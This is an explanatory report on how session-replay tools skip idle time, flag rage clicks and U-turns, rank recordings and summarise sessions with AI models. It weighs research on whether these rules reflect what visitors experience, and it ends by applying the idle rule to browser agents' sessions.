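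The U-turn has clearer rules. Hotjar marks one when a visitor returns directly to the previous URL within seven seconds. Uxify, a website performance company, is stricter and requires a stay of five seconds or less without any click, scroll or input, as Dachev explains in *U-turns*. A visitor who opens a page, scrolls down for three seconds and goes back has made a U-turn by Hotjar's rule but not by Uxify's.

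Microsoft has not published the threshold for its quick back signal, although it says the threshold is tied to the time people spend on the page. It also describes the signal in two ways within one paragraph, first as a click to another website and then as a move from a new page to the previous one. PPC Land's *Explaining quick back* points out that these imply different fixes. The site may need better outgoing links if people are coming straight back from other websites, but its menus may be confusing if they are coming back from its own pages. Microsoft has long promised in its documentation that a future release will adapt the threshold to each site, but this had not happened as of August 2026.

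Clarity flags excessive scrolling when a session has more vertical scrolling than "the expected average". Microsoft doesn't explain whether that average comes from the same page, the same site or all of Clarity's customers, or how far above it a session must be. The choice of average matters a lot for a site with long articles, where a contented reader scrolls much further than a lost visitor on a short page. The flag also applies to a whole session, so it is more useful for choosing a recording than for finding a moment within it.

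### False alarms and how vendors exclude them

People often click quickly and repeatedly on calendars, photo galleries, page numbers and quantity buttons. Someone booking a July holiday in December, for example, has to click a calendar's "next month" arrow seven times. Fullstory warned customers in its launch post that "Next" and "Previous" buttons could set off the rule. It added that they might want to redesign anything that needs so many clicks, which is reasonable advice for some calendars.

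Text selection causes false alarms too. In most browsers, a double click selects a word and a triple click selects a paragraph, so a visitor copying a paragraph can trigger PostHog's basic rule with one triple click. A minimum of three clicks excludes a single double click, but two quick double clicks add up to four. Harness' *What is a Rage Click?* explains that strict limits miss frustrated people, while loose limits flag people who aren't frustrated.

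Most vendors let customers exempt particular elements. Fullstory users can mute an element in the settings or add a label to the page's code, but either change affects only new sessions, so the false rage clicks in older recordings remain. Datadog's customers have asked for a similar label, according to PPC Land.

PostHog now excludes the most common cases from rage-click detection by default. It ignores buttons labelled "next", "previous", ">" or "<". Its default settings dated May 30, 2026 also exclude "+" and "-" buttons and repeated clicks in text fields. The symbols must match a button's whole label, as PostHog's release notes explain. Otherwise, the hyphen in "sign-up" would exempt a sign-up button.

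Because of these exemptions, PostHog's default rule misses a real rage click when a visitor clicks a broken "next" button ten times. Sentry's rule handles this better because it depends on the page's response, so it flags the broken button and ignores the calendar that turns a month at each click.

Sentry has the opposite problem with buttons that work without changing the page. A "Download" button may only save a file, and a "Print" button may only open the browser's print window. Sentry could record dead clicks on both, and rage clicks if the visitor tries again. Sentry's *Replay Issues* tells developers to list such buttons in a setting called "slowClickIgnoreSelectors", but somebody has to notice the false alarms first. PostHog has a similar exemption for dead clicks.

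False alarms are harder to correct for U-turns, because a visitor may return quickly either because the page disappointed them or because it answered their question at once. A shopper comparing prices may open six products, glance at each price and go back every time. PPC Land cites an analysis by RicketyRoo, a marketing agency, of U-turns on four types of page. The flagged visits tended to be longer, with people sampling pages. After the agency's recommended changes, U-turns rose on three of the four page types while conversions (visits that ended in a purchase or another result the site wanted) improved. Exempting certain buttons would not remove false alarms like these, because a good visit can contain the same clicks and page changes as a bad one.

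## How do the products choose which sessions and moments to show first?

Markers help viewers only after they open a recording. By then, the site has chosen which visits to record, and the product has usually put some sessions at the top of a list. Several products also offer a highlights reel or an AI summary that directs viewers to particular moments.

### What a site records

Sentry's *Configuration* describes two recording rates that a developer sets separately, both zero by default. One is the share of all sessions to record from the start. The other applies when an error happens. Sentry then keeps up to a minute of events from before the error and records until the session ends. To do this, the recorder has to run throughout the visit and hold the latest events in a buffer.

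Suppose an online shop has 100,000 sessions a month, with errors in 2% of them. It records 10% of all sessions and every session with an error. The shop ends up with 10,000 full recordings, about 200 of which contain an error, and another 1,800 that begin shortly before one. This means 17% of its recordings contain an error, compared with 2% of its sessions. Someone who picked recordings at random would overestimate the site's error rate by a factor of more than eight.

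A minute is enough to show what led to many errors, but not all. In the checkout example, the shopper presses "Pay" at 1:50 and the bank's notice appears at 3:50. If a script error accompanied the notice, the recording would begin no earlier than 2:50. The viewer would see a minute of the "processing" message, then the notice and the shopper's return, but not the shopper entering card details or pressing "Pay" the first time. If the page handled the refusal without an error, the session would be recorded only if it was randomly sampled.

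Visitors can also trigger a recording by submitting feedback. According to Sentry's *Replay Details*, the replay then includes up to 60 seconds before the feedback on the web, or 30 on mobile. Sentry recommends this for problems that produce no error, such as missing content, but it works only if visitors submit feedback.

Other limits affect which visits have recordings available. By default, Sentry sends nothing from a randomly sampled session until it is five seconds long, so the sample excludes people who leave sooner. It also stops recording if a page makes more than 10,000 DOM changes at once, because recording them could slow the site down. Recordings that nobody opens eventually expire. Datadog keeps them for 30 days unless a customer extends the period, and Sentry keeps them for 90 days on paid plans.

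### Which sessions head the list

Hotjar used to list the newest recordings first. Hotjar's *Cut through the noise and find your most relevant recordings* introduced a relevance ranking from "Very High" to "Very Low", so that customers could start with the recordings most likely to be useful. Hotjar's *Recordings Playback List Guide* names nine factors in the score:

- session duration, pages visited and number of actions
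- typing, use of forms, and events that the site sends through JavaScript
- rage clicks, U-turns and console errors

Hotjar does not publish the weights. Most of the factors measure how much the visitor did, and Hotjar acknowledged at launch that relevant recordings would often be longer and contain more actions. A satisfied shopper who spends 25 minutes comparing paint could easily rank above a shopper whose bank declined their card.

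Two later scores measure frustration and engagement separately. The frustration score uses signals such as U-turns, rage clicks and negative feedback. Hotjar's *Level up your prioritization with frustration and engagement scores* describes the engagement score as using inputs such as session duration and the amount of activity. A customer can filter for the checkout page and then sort by frustration. This would probably work better than sorting by relevance for finding the declined card, but only if the shopper rage-clicked, turned back or complained.

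PostHog's equivalent is an activity score. PostHog's *Creating scanners* says the score uses interactions, errors and navigation to estimate how much happens in a recording, but gives no formula. Tessl's *Finding sessions to watch* reproduces PostHog's instructions for AI assistants that help customers choose recordings. The instructions recommend the activity score as the default when a customer has no particular goal, but warn that it "rewards raw interaction volume". A filter for errors or a key page is better when the customer knows what to look for.

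In the worked example in those instructions, a customer asks why people are "bouncing" on the pricing page, meaning that they arrive and soon leave. The assistant finds sessions that include the page, reverts to the default of sorting by activity score, and presents the three to five most active. But people who bounce do very little, so the sessions the customer asked about will tend to be near the bottom of the list.

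PostHog also lets customers sort by errors or filter by number of clicks, key presses and mouse movements. Its *How to watch recordings* lists a ready-made "Frustration signals" collection of sessions from the past week with multiple rage clicks or exceptions (script errors).

Contentsquare's *What is Frustration score?* describes a score that partly reflects what visitors don't do. The score uses a decision tree (a branching series of tests) and an algorithm trained on user feedback. Contentsquare publishes the thresholds for most of its signals but not their weights. Three clicks on an element within two seconds count as a rage click. Hovering over the same element five times for at least three seconds in total also counts as friction, as does a page that takes three seconds or more to load.

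A page visit without any clicks also counts. For individual pages, Contentsquare also counts more than ten seconds without a click or a hover, which it treats as a sign of possible confusion or disengagement. Early versions of rrweb fast-forward through gaps of the same length, so Contentsquare's rule could draw attention to a pause that another player would hide. However, it would also penalise an article that people read quietly to the end. Contentsquare lists low activity only for the page-level score, so inactivity may have little or no effect on which sessions come first.

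LogRocket ranks problems instead of sessions. LogRocket's *Galileo AI*, named after the company's AI features, describes a model that estimates how severe each problem is from "generic counts of actions" and customers' past judgements. The model reduces a list that may contain thousands of problems to between five and 25. A problem has to occur at least three times to count as severe, so a fault that occurs only once will not make the list, even if it blocks a very large order.

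### Which moments go into a highlights reel

Microsoft Clarity can also choose moments within a recording. Microsoft's *Turn Long Session Recordings into Short Insights with Clarity Highlights* describes a reel of "key events like taps, clicks, form inputs, and smart UI moments". The reel skips uneventful stretches but keeps some context around each event. With autoplay on, reels play one after another.

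In Microsoft's example, a six-minute recording becomes a 90-second reel. The invented checkout session is also six minutes long, and rrweb's ordinary skipping plays it in 70 seconds. A reel of that length is therefore not necessarily more selective than a player that skips idle time. A reel would save more time on a session with constant mouse movement, which keeps rrweb from skipping but may not qualify as a key event.

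Taps, clicks and form inputs are all visitor actions. Only the "smart UI moments", which Microsoft does not define, might include a change the page makes by itself. A reel of the checkout session would probably show both clicks on "Pay", but Microsoft doesn't say enough to tell whether it would show the notice between them.

### AI summaries that work from logs

Most of the main vendors now use AI models to write a short summary of a session, with links to the moments it mentions. The information the vendor gives the model limits what the summary can contain.

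Heap, an analytics product owned by Contentsquare, is unusually open about what it sends to the model that summarizes sessions. Heap's *Session Replay Summaries* lists the site's name, address and industry, the visitor's device, and the length of the session. For each page, Heap also sends clicks, frustration signals, speed measurements, script errors and failed requests, along with averages for those pages so the model can compare the visit with a typical one. The list includes neither images nor the DOM. The data can therefore show that the shopper pressed "Pay" twice, four minutes apart, but not what the page displayed in between.

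The result has sections for key insights, possible problems and a detailed account of the visit. The last two include time-coded links. Heap can also summarise up to 100 sessions together, but it lists possible problems only for groups of 25 or fewer sessions.

Sentry's summary divides the session into chapters, each covering related breadcrumbs (log entries for things like clicks and page changes), network requests and console messages. Red chapters contain errors and pink ones contain the visitor's feedback. The viewer can expand a chapter to see the entries behind it, which makes it fairly easy to check the summary against the log but doesn't reveal anything the log left out.

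### Galileo Highlights and Datadog's smart chapters

LogRocket's *Galileo Highlights* describes a feature that summarises up to ten sessions of one user, both together and separately. This suits support staff, who may want to know what a customer has been doing over several days before they answer a complaint. LogRocket's *Galileo Highlights API* shows that phrases in the summary, such as "encounters an error loading settings", are links. Each link contains the recording's identifier and a time in milliseconds, so clicking it opens the replay at that moment. A company can have the summary sent straight to its ticketing system.

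It is less clear what the model receives. LogRocket promises that Highlights "sees exactly what you would see", which suggests rendered pages, but the promise is part of an explanation that summaries leave out redacted fields, so it may refer only to redaction. For the descriptions of problems, LogRocket writes that Galileo "ingests session events" to "watch" sessions. It also says that most of its models are language models or multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. The model may therefore receive the event log, images of the page, or both.

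Datadog's summaries cover the visitor's intent, main actions, signs of friction and outcome, with links to specific moments. Its "smart chapters" divide the timeline into labelled stages, such as "Browse lighting" and "Review cart and checkout", and the viewer can jump between them. Unlike a click icon, a chapter title shows what the visitor was trying to do.

Ma and Motgi's *Understand session replays faster with AI summaries and smart chapters* mentions hesitation, repeated actions and visible errors as signs of friction that Datadog's summaries can report. Hesitation would be a useful addition, since most players skip pauses. But Datadog does not specify whether the model gets images, the DOM or only a log. It generates summaries and chapters only for sessions that last at least 45 seconds and include at least four user actions, so a session in which someone opens a page, clicks a broken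 button twice and leaves will not get them.

### Replay Vision

PostHog's Replay Vision, which went on sale in July 2026, gives a model a video of the session. PostHog's *Multimodal models need video. We froze time to give it to them* explains that the company first tried giving a language model the rrweb event stream. The stream was often many megabytes long, too much for the model to process at once. It also recorded changes to the page without showing how they looked. For example, it might record that a button had gained the label "is-disabled", but the page had to be rendered in a browser to show that the button had turned grey and slid under a cookie banner.

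PostHog plays each recording in a browser and captures it as a video file. An early version played recordings at 8× and captured the screen in real time, but on busy servers the videos froze or skipped parts of the session. The current version controls the browser's clock and moves it forward by one frame only after capturing the previous frame, so the same recording always produces the same video.

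According to PostHog's *Replay Vision*, the process works like this:

1. A customer writes an instruction for a "scanner", such as a question to answer about each session.
2. PostHog renders a matching recording as a sped-up video and trims out the inactive periods.
3. Google's Gemini model processes the video and can then request the logged events around the moments that matter to its answer. If the recording includes network requests, it can also request the failed and slow ones.
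4. The model returns its answer, a key moment and a judgement of how worth watching the session is.

The answer can be a yes or no, a score, a category or a written summary. PostHog's *Replay Vision watches the session recordings you never will* adds that each result links to the exact moment in the recording. A "Highlights" tab collects failures, struggles and payment problems from all of a customer's scanners, and each card shows how many similar sessions it represents.

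Another version of PostHog's documentation describes sending the raw events, including rage clicks and dead clicks, together with the video. A model that gets a list of rage clicks at the start may look for problems only around them, so it is less likely to find something the rules missed than a model that processes the video first.

PostHog describes two cases from its own product. In one, visitors clicked a line of plain text that looked like a button, which a good dead click rule might also have caught. In the other, people typed the exact name of an existing event into a search box and got "No results", because the page had stored an empty result and kept showing it for up to a minute. The page responded to the typing and showed no error message, so the usual frustration rules had little to detect. PostHog chose these cases, but the second does show the advantage of having the rendered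 page.

Older methods still determine much of what the model processes. According to PostHog's *Running scanners*, scanners exclude recordings shorter than 15 seconds and those with less than ten seconds or more than an hour of activity. Scanners set up in the editor also default to roughly the top 65% of sessions by activity score. PostHog advises customers to include all recordings if they want to find people who give up or drift away, because those sessions look uneventful. Customers can also pick recordings by hand, which bypasses the activity score but not the minimum lengths.

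Cost is one reason to scan only some recordings. The default model costs about five cents a recording. PostHog's median customer could scan a quarter's recordings for about $17, but a site with 100,000 recordings a month would pay $5,000 a month. In its first three weeks, Replay Vision processed about 61,000 recordings a day, according to PostHog. That is more than customers' staff opened, but only about 0.2% of the recordings captured.

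The instructions can also lead the model back to familiar signals. PostHog warns customers that confusion is not observable and tells them to ask about signals such as rage clicks and repeated attempts instead. Its setup program automatically creates three scanners, one of which processes only sessions with rage clicks. Asking about observable signals makes the results easier to verify, but a scanner that looks for rage clicks in sessions already selected for them adds little to the old rage-click rule.

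Trimming could also remove important moments. PostHog says its scanners can catch loading spinners that never finish, but if the visitor waits without touching the page, the trimmed video may show only a few seconds of the spinner. PostHog does not explain how it defines inactivity for these videos. If its rule resembles rrweb's, the bank's ten-second notice would be cut before the model received the video.

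### Which methods could find the bank's notice?

The notice is a useful test because it appears while the shopper is doing nothing. The table covers the case where the site recorded the session and the notice caused no script error, failed request or custom event.

| Method | What it uses | Could it find the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry: error-triggered recording | Errors | No |
| Hotjar: relevance score | Amount of activity, rage clicks, U-turns, console errors | No |
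| PostHog: activity score | Interactions, errors, navigation | No |
| Contentsquare: frustration score | Input patterns, lack of input, loading times, errors | No, though the long wait might count |
| Microsoft: Clarity Highlights | Clicks, taps, form inputs, "smart UI moments" | Unclear |
| Heap: summaries | Clicks, frustration signals, errors, page measurements | No |
| Sentry: summaries | Breadcrumbs, network requests, console messages | Only if the log contains its text |
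| LogRocket: Galileo Highlights | Not fully specified | Unclear |
| Datadog: summaries and chapters | Not specified | Unclear |
| PostHog: Replay Vision | Video without inactive periods, then events on request | Yes, unless trimming removes it |

### How accurate are the AI summaries?

None of these vendors appears to have published a test of how often its summaries are right or how many important moments they miss. LogRocket's FAQ includes a question about how it ensures that its AI is accurate. LogRocket responds with a link to OpenAI's safety documentation and says that the potential for harm is minimal because it uses AI only to describe user experiences. PostHog warns that when a session is ambiguous, the model's "default is to make something up", and advises customers to specify what the answer should be when the evidence is insufficient. Customers can rate each result, and PostHog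 uses the ratings to guide later scans but does not publish the totals.

The closest published tests come from usability research. *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to assess 16 product configurators, which customers use to choose options for a product, against 18 criteria. The model reported 148 problems in 288 assessments. By majority vote, reviewers judged 88.5% of its problem descriptions and 98% of its suggested improvements plausible.

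That is encouraging, but the reviewers checked only the problems the model reported, not the 140 assessments in which it found none, so the result doesn't show how many problems it missed. A plausible problem may also never have troubled a real visitor. In *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model generated advice from screen recordings, and software engineers found the advice clear, plausible and mostly complete. That study also measured readers' opinions of the output. A direct test for session replay would have people watch full recordings and mark the important moments, then count how many of those moments the summary included.

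The benefits that vendors claim are mostly time savings. Ma and Motgi write that Datadog's summaries "dramatically" reduce the time needed to reach a conclusion, but give no figure. LogRocket's *Solve user-reported issues* reports that ShipStation, a shipping software company, saves 46 hours a week, and quotes the company's support managers as saying that Galileo Highlights helps them understand problems faster. Summaries can save time for a support team that would otherwise watch every recording, but the time saved is not evidence that the summaries picked the right moments.

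## What do these conventions assume about people, and does the evidence bear it out?

Skipping, marking and ranking all start from the log of a visit, so they depend on assumptions about how the log relates to what the visitor was experiencing. Vendors seldom state these assumptions, but their rules imply five.

| Assumption | Devices that rest on it |
|---|---|
| Important moments come with input | Click markers, highlights reels |
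| A stretch without input holds nothing of interest | Skip inactivity, condensed progress bars, trimmed videos for AI models |
| Trouble shows in the visitor's own behaviour | Rage clicks, thrashed cursors, U-turns, frustration scores |
| A fault leaves a technical trace | Error markers, dead clicks, error clicks, error-triggered recording |
| Eventful sessions deserve attention first | Relevance and activity scores, minimum lengths for AI summaries |

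These assumptions don't have to hold every time. Someone with time to watch ten recordings only needs a rule that works better than picking ten at random. A support worker who wants to know what happened to one customer needs the assumptions to be much more reliable, because a skipped stretch or a missing marker can mislead them.

### The case for rough rules

The practitioners' guide *Session Recordings* gives the example of a site with 1,000 visits a day, averaging a minute and a half each, which produces 25 hours of recordings daily. The makers of the replay tool TryMyUI Stream explain on the website of CXL, a marketing training company, that they automated the search for frustrating moments because people have limited time to watch. They chose the rage click as their first marker because it was "obvious". Using rules to detect markers like this is also much cheaper than having an AI model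 process every recording.

The rules can find broken or confusing parts of a page. Microsoft's blog post *Rage Clicks* describes how the Bing team noticed many "missed clicks" on the search box, meaning clicks that changed nothing on the page. A designer can check a finding like that by clicking in the same place, without knowing whether the visitors were annoyed.

A rule that misses most cases can still find a recurring fault, and many faults recur. Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, had 234 people use their computers as usual for an hour and log anything that frustrated them. They logged 185 incidents, on the web and elsewhere. Of the 107 incidents for which participants answered a follow-up question, 84% had happened before. Suppose a broken button affects 50 visitors, and each has only a 10% chance of reacting in a way that sets off a marker. If they react independently, the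 chance of at least one marker is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%. Repetition doesn't help with a fault that never provokes the reaction the rule looks for, or help the support worker, whose customer will probably be among the 90% without a marker.

### Do important moments come with input?

Input is a good guide to what a person is looking at. In *User See, User Point*, Huang, White and Buscher (2012) tracked the eyes and mouse pointers of 36 people as each did 32 web searches. When people clicked, the pointer was typically 74 pixels from where they were looking. The distance was 167 pixels when they moved the pointer around while examining the page, and 233 when the pointer had been still for at least a second. A click marker therefore takes the viewer to a moment when it is fairly easy to tell where the visitor was looking.

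The pointer also lags behind the eyes by about 700 milliseconds on average, so a player that returns to normal speed at the next pointer movement probably does so slightly after the visitor has noticed whatever made them move.

Clicks alone miss a lot of what people consider. Huang, White and Dumais (2011), in *No Clicks, No Problem*, logged clicks and pointer positions for 366,473 searches by Microsoft employees. People were more likely to click a result if they had already hovered over it and moved away without clicking. The click rate was 7% with no such hover, 16.7% after one, and 25.2% after five. Adding hovers to clicks also improved estimates of which results were relevant, raising the correlation with human judges' ratings from 0.42 to 0.49.

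A hover marker would be hard to interpret, though, because the same movement could mean rejection or interest depending on the result's position. People who hovered over the top result without clicking were less likely to click it later, while those who did the same with lower results were more likely to.

The most important moment of a visit sometimes involves no input. Someone who searches for an exchange rate may read it on the results page and leave satisfied, which search researchers call good abandonment. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) sampled Google searches after which people neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. They judged that an ideal results page could have answered 31.8% of these searches on computers in the United States and 54.8% on phones. The lowest figure was 19%, for computers in Japan.

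Those are upper limits, because the researchers had to guess from the words of each search what the person wanted. When they then checked the results pages Google returned in the three countries studied, the pages had clearly or possibly answered 56% of the answerable searches on computers and 70% of those on phones. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues likewise point out in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* that people who never click may still be satisfied, although analysts usually assume they are not.

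For people, then, the assumption suits pages where success requires an action, such as paying for something, but works badly for a help article, a price list or a page of opening hours, where a visitor can succeed by reading.

### What do people do when they pause?

In the 2012 eye-tracking study, the pointer was still for 58.8% of the time while people's eyes kept moving around the page. A player would skip much less than that, because Huang and colleagues counted any stillness of a second or more, and people may type or turn a scroll wheel while the pointer is still. The still time works out at about 15 seconds per search, probably spread over several pauses, so few pauses would have exceeded rrweb's ten-second threshold. More would have exceeded LiveSession's four-second threshold.

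Participants also differed widely, with one leaving the pointer still 29% of the time and another 79%. A player that uses the same threshold for both will skip far more of the second person's reading, even if both read equally carefully.

Pauses can also contain what annoys a visitor. *How Is Your User Feeling?* (Hibbeln, Jenkins and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that used slow pages to frustrate people. In it, 126 American students pretended to buy a particular laptop bag from a mock online shop. For about half of them, chosen at random, clicking the link to the next page dimmed the screen, disabled the links and brought up a series of eight-second loading messages, after which they had to click again. This happened three times. Afterwards, these students rated their feelings at an average of 3.82 on a nine-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant, compared with 7.45 for students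 whose pages loaded normally.

Each of those waits lasted at least 16 seconds. If a student kept the mouse still, the early rrweb player would play the wait in about five seconds, so a viewer would see the loading messages but get little sense of how long they lasted.

Similar cases occur in ordinary computer use. Hertzum and Hornbæk found that people resolved 28 of the 185 frustrating incidents by waiting. One person "patiently waited an extra 30 secs" for a web page to load. The median frustration in these incidents was six out of nine, so the people who waited were not necessarily calm.

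Guides for analysts recommend looking for pauses. CXL's *Analyze session recordings* lists "long pauses or delays where the user may be lost" alongside rage clicks and quick returns to the previous page. *Session Recordings* suggests analysts ask "Where do they hesitate?" It also recommends skipping pauses in recordings longer than two minutes, then turning the setting off to study an interesting section.

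That advice works if something else, such as a failed form entry, draws the analyst to the right section. If the hesitation is the only sign of trouble, the analyst may skip it without noticing. Shaded idle stretches on the timeline make this less likely.

The pause before someone leaves is especially easy to miss. Suppose a visitor studies a delivery charge for 30 seconds, then moves the pointer to close the tab. The movement is an input event, so rrweb plays the 30 seconds before it in five. The viewer sees the delivery charge and the departure but may not realise how long the visitor spent deciding.

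Most very long gaps are probably as empty as the players assume. *Session Recordings* gives the example of a 55-minute recording with a 52-minute pause, during which the visitor has probably switched tabs or gone for coffee. But the assumption that nothing interesting happens without input fails for many shorter pauses, including some that exceed the players' thresholds. Nobody seems to have measured how the contents of pauses change with their length, although an eye tracker could show whether people were still reading after ten, 30 or 60 seconds.

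### Does trouble show in what visitors do?

In the mock shop, annoyance affected how people used the mouse. Hibbeln and colleagues stopped recording during the waits, so their comparison covers only the shopping in between. Students who had to wait moved the pointer an average of 12,131 pixels, compared with 6,540 for the others. They also moved it more slowly, at 120 pixels per second instead of 173. Using only distance and speed, a statistical model correctly identified a student's group 81.7% of the time.

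The researchers think negative emotion makes it harder to control attention. Other things on the page distract people and pull their hand slightly off course, which lengthens the path. Distraction also slows their reactions, so they move more slowly to leave time to correct the path. Another of the researchers' experiments supports this. They gave some of 65 online workers an unfair intelligence test and the rest an easy one, then had everyone sort the same six numbers. Those who had taken the unfair test moved the pointer 30% further than the others.

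An accuracy of 81.7% is less impressive when few visitors are frustrated. The model caught 81.3% of the students who had to wait and wrongly flagged 17.7% of the others. At the same rates, on a site with 1,000 sessions and 100 frustrated visitors, it would flag 81 of the frustrated visitors and 159 of the other 900. Only about a third of the flagged sessions would belong to frustrated people. That is still more than three times as good as choosing sessions at random, so the model could be a useful filter.

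Feelings are also harder to infer from mouse movements on real websites than in the mock shop, where everyone had the same task. Hibbeln and colleagues asked 80 students in Germany and Hong Kong to complete five tasks on a Dell or Volkswagen website and rate their feelings after each. Their model explained 17% of the variation in the ratings when tested on new people, but only 5% when tested on new tasks. A visitor to a real site may move the mouse a long way because they are frustrated or because they are comparing several laptops.

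The strongest evidence against inferring mood from mouse movements comes from everyday use. In *Show me how you use your mouse*, Freihaut and Göritz (2024) had 179 people install an app that prompted them once an hour for 14 days. Each time, it recorded five minutes of ordinary mouse use, gave them a short clicking task and asked how positive and how excited they felt. The researchers calculated dozens of mouse-movement features from 10,760 of these measurements and looked for links with the ratings, but found "weak and sporadic relationships" at best.

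These results may be compatible. Hibbeln and colleagues deliberately upset people and measured them soon afterwards, while Freihaut and Göritz asked people about whatever mood they were already in. Few of them may have been angry at a web page when the prompt appeared. A recording could still show a sudden reaction to a broken button even if it doesn't show a generally bad mood. But Freihaut and Göritz's study is a good reason to distrust signals based on mouse movement alone, such as Fullstory's thrashed cursor.

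Rage clicks are a more specific reaction than a wandering pointer. PPC Land argues that a visitor who leaves immediately may have found what they wanted, but a rage click is rarely a good sign. Fullstory reported about 25% more rage clicks on Cyber Monday in 2023, which would fit with busy sites responding slowly. But if that figure is a count rather than a rate, heavier traffic alone could explain it.

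No vendor or researcher appears to have published a comparison of rage clicks or dead clicks with what visitors reported feeling. PPC Land notes that vendors have disagreed about how much weight a site should give to rage clicks. Fullstory counts a session as frustrated only when several kinds of signal occur together, which should reduce false alarms but will also miss frustrated visitors who react in only one way.

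Researchers could run the missing test fairly easily by repeating Hertzum and Hornbæk's hour of logging with a session recorder running, then comparing the times of the reported incidents with the markers. This would show how many frustrating incidents get a marker and how many markers match a frustrating incident, neither of which vendors publish.

The existing study suggests that many incidents would get no marker. People resolved 14% of them by repeating earlier steps, which is the response most like a rage click, though it also includes restarting a program. They resolved 15% by waiting and 11% by trying another approach. They failed to resolve 26%, and some of them gave up or put the problem off, which may leave no unusual pattern of clicks.

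People's behaviour sometimes shows that they are having trouble. There is reasonable evidence that mouse movement shows this just after a strong annoyance, but poor evidence that it does in everyday use. The rage click is the best-known signal, and its link with reported frustration is plausible but untested.

### Do faults leave a technical trace?

Error markers record what the software did, so they don't require interpreting people. But much of what frustrates people isn't an error. Hertzum and Hornbæk sorted their incidents into three groups. The study did not collect technical logs, so the last column of this table is an inference about what a web recorder could log.

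| Group | Share of incidents | Examples | Likely technical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 49% | Slow, frozen or crashed systems; functions that don't work | Often a slow request, a failed request or a script error |
| Usability | 36% | Pop-ups, things that are hard to find, accidental selections | Usually none |
| Utility | 16% | Unsatisfactory content, missing functions, uncertainty about payment | Usually none |

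Roughly half of the incidents therefore came from systems that may have been working as their makers intended. Some of these were among the most frustrating. The four incidents about payment had a median frustration of eight out of nine. One participant complained about services that only reveal they cost money after the customer has finished everything. A web page can do that without a script error or failed request.

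Even a serious technical fault can be recorded poorly. The recorder is a script on the page, so if another script freezes the page for 15 seconds, the recorder usually freezes too. It can't log clicks until the page recovers, and the gap may look like inactivity. If the browser crashes, any data the recorder hasn't yet sent is lost, which could include the last few seconds before the crash. Freezes and crashes made up a fifth of the incidents in the study, although many happened in desktop programs, where no web recorder would have been running.

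The assumption is partly right. Technical markers are a sensible first place to look when software breaks, and they don't depend on how the visitor reacts. But they reveal little about confusing designs, unwelcome content or a fault that the software handles as a normal result, such as the bank's notice in the checkout example.

### Do eventful sessions deserve attention first?

Some evidence suggests that people who are struggling are more active. Huang and colleagues examined 859 short questions that people typed into Bing and then abandoned without a click. For 184 of them, one of the researchers found the answer in the text of a result that the person hovered over, so these people had probably succeeded. They moved the pointer an average of 1,084 pixels, while the people who had probably failed moved it 1,521 pixels, or 40% further. The frustrated students in the mock shop also moved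 the pointer further, so sorting sessions by activity should put somewhat more of the troubled ones at the top of the list.

However, the published standard errors imply that distances within each group of searchers typically varied by 1,300 to 1,800 pixels, three to four times the difference between the averages. Many satisfied searchers must therefore have moved the pointer further than many dissatisfied ones. The two studies also found opposite results for speed. The searchers who probably failed moved the pointer faster than those who succeeded, while the frustrated students moved it more slowly than the others.

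A score that also rises with clicks, typing and page visits will often put satisfied customers near the top, like the shopper who spent 25 minutes comparing paint. Whether they should come first depends on what the analyst wants to learn. *Session Recordings* recommends starting with people who bought something or signed up, partly because their recordings contain fewer irrelevant visits. It then suggests people who began a purchase or a form but didn't finish. In both cases the analyst uses the pages visited or a custom event to choose sessions by outcome, regardless of the amount of activity.

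The guide also gives an invented example of how a selection of recordings can mislead. An analyst watches 100 visits and finds that only five people stopped at a new section of the homepage. All five became customers, compared with one of the other 95, so the low number who stopped is not a good reason to remove the section. How often something appears in the recordings is a poor measure of its importance, and an activity score affects which things appear often.

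No vendor appears to have tested whether people learn more from the sessions at the top of its list than from a random selection. A test could give one group of analysts the top 50 sessions and another group 50 random ones, then count the distinct, confirmed problems each group found. The indirect evidence gives some support for watching eventful sessions first when the aim is to find visitors who are actively struggling, but none when the aim is to understand those who leave quietly.

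## What happens when the idle rule is applied to an agent's session?

In each step of its work, an agent observes the page, its model chooses an action, and the software around the model carries out that action in the browser. The session therefore consists of short bursts of input with motionless pauses between them. Vendors wrote their skipping rules for people. Those rules assume that important moments come with input and that a stretch without input is empty, and an agent's session is a hard test of both assumptions.

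### What an agent does between two clicks

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a minimal agent in which only a small part of each step acts on the page. The program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction and the history of earlier screenshots and actions. The model returns a list of actions, such as a click at a given point followed by typing. The program carries them out in order, takes another screenshot and starts again. It stops when the model returns no more actions or the run reaches its step limit.

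Many agents add stages to this loop. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two of the leading open-source agents of the time. In one, Agent S2, a large model writes a plan for the step, and a smaller model turns the plan into screen coordinates. After the click, the large model checks a new screenshot to see whether the action worked. The other, GTA1, generates several plans at once, and a judge model picks one.

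An agent produces input events only when it clicks or types. Its planning, judging and checking usually happen on a server, where the recorder can't log them. The recorder also doesn't log it when the agent takes a screenshot or reads the DOM.

The software also usually waits a fixed time after each action so the page can react before the next screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found waits of zero to ten seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of computer tasks. A ten-second wait would push almost every step over rrweb's ten-second threshold, however fast the model was.

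During a typical pause, the page reacts to the last action for the first second or two. After that, most pages don't change while the model works.

### How an agent's input differs from a person's

The most detailed comparison of agents with people is *FP-Agent*, by Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026). They built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping, and reading and answering a forum thread) and logged every visitor's input. Seven agents each made 1,000 attempts, divided equally among the tasks. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. In addition, 56 students did each task three times on their own computers.

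Pointer movement showed the clearest difference between people and agents. People produced continuous streams of movement. The agents moved the pointer only to click, jumping to the target in a single movement and immediately pressing and releasing the button.

A person reading a page often nudges the mouse, and web replay players rely on that movement to avoid counting the time as idle. An agent that spends a minute on the same page leaves no sign of activity, so the idle rule would count that minute as idle.

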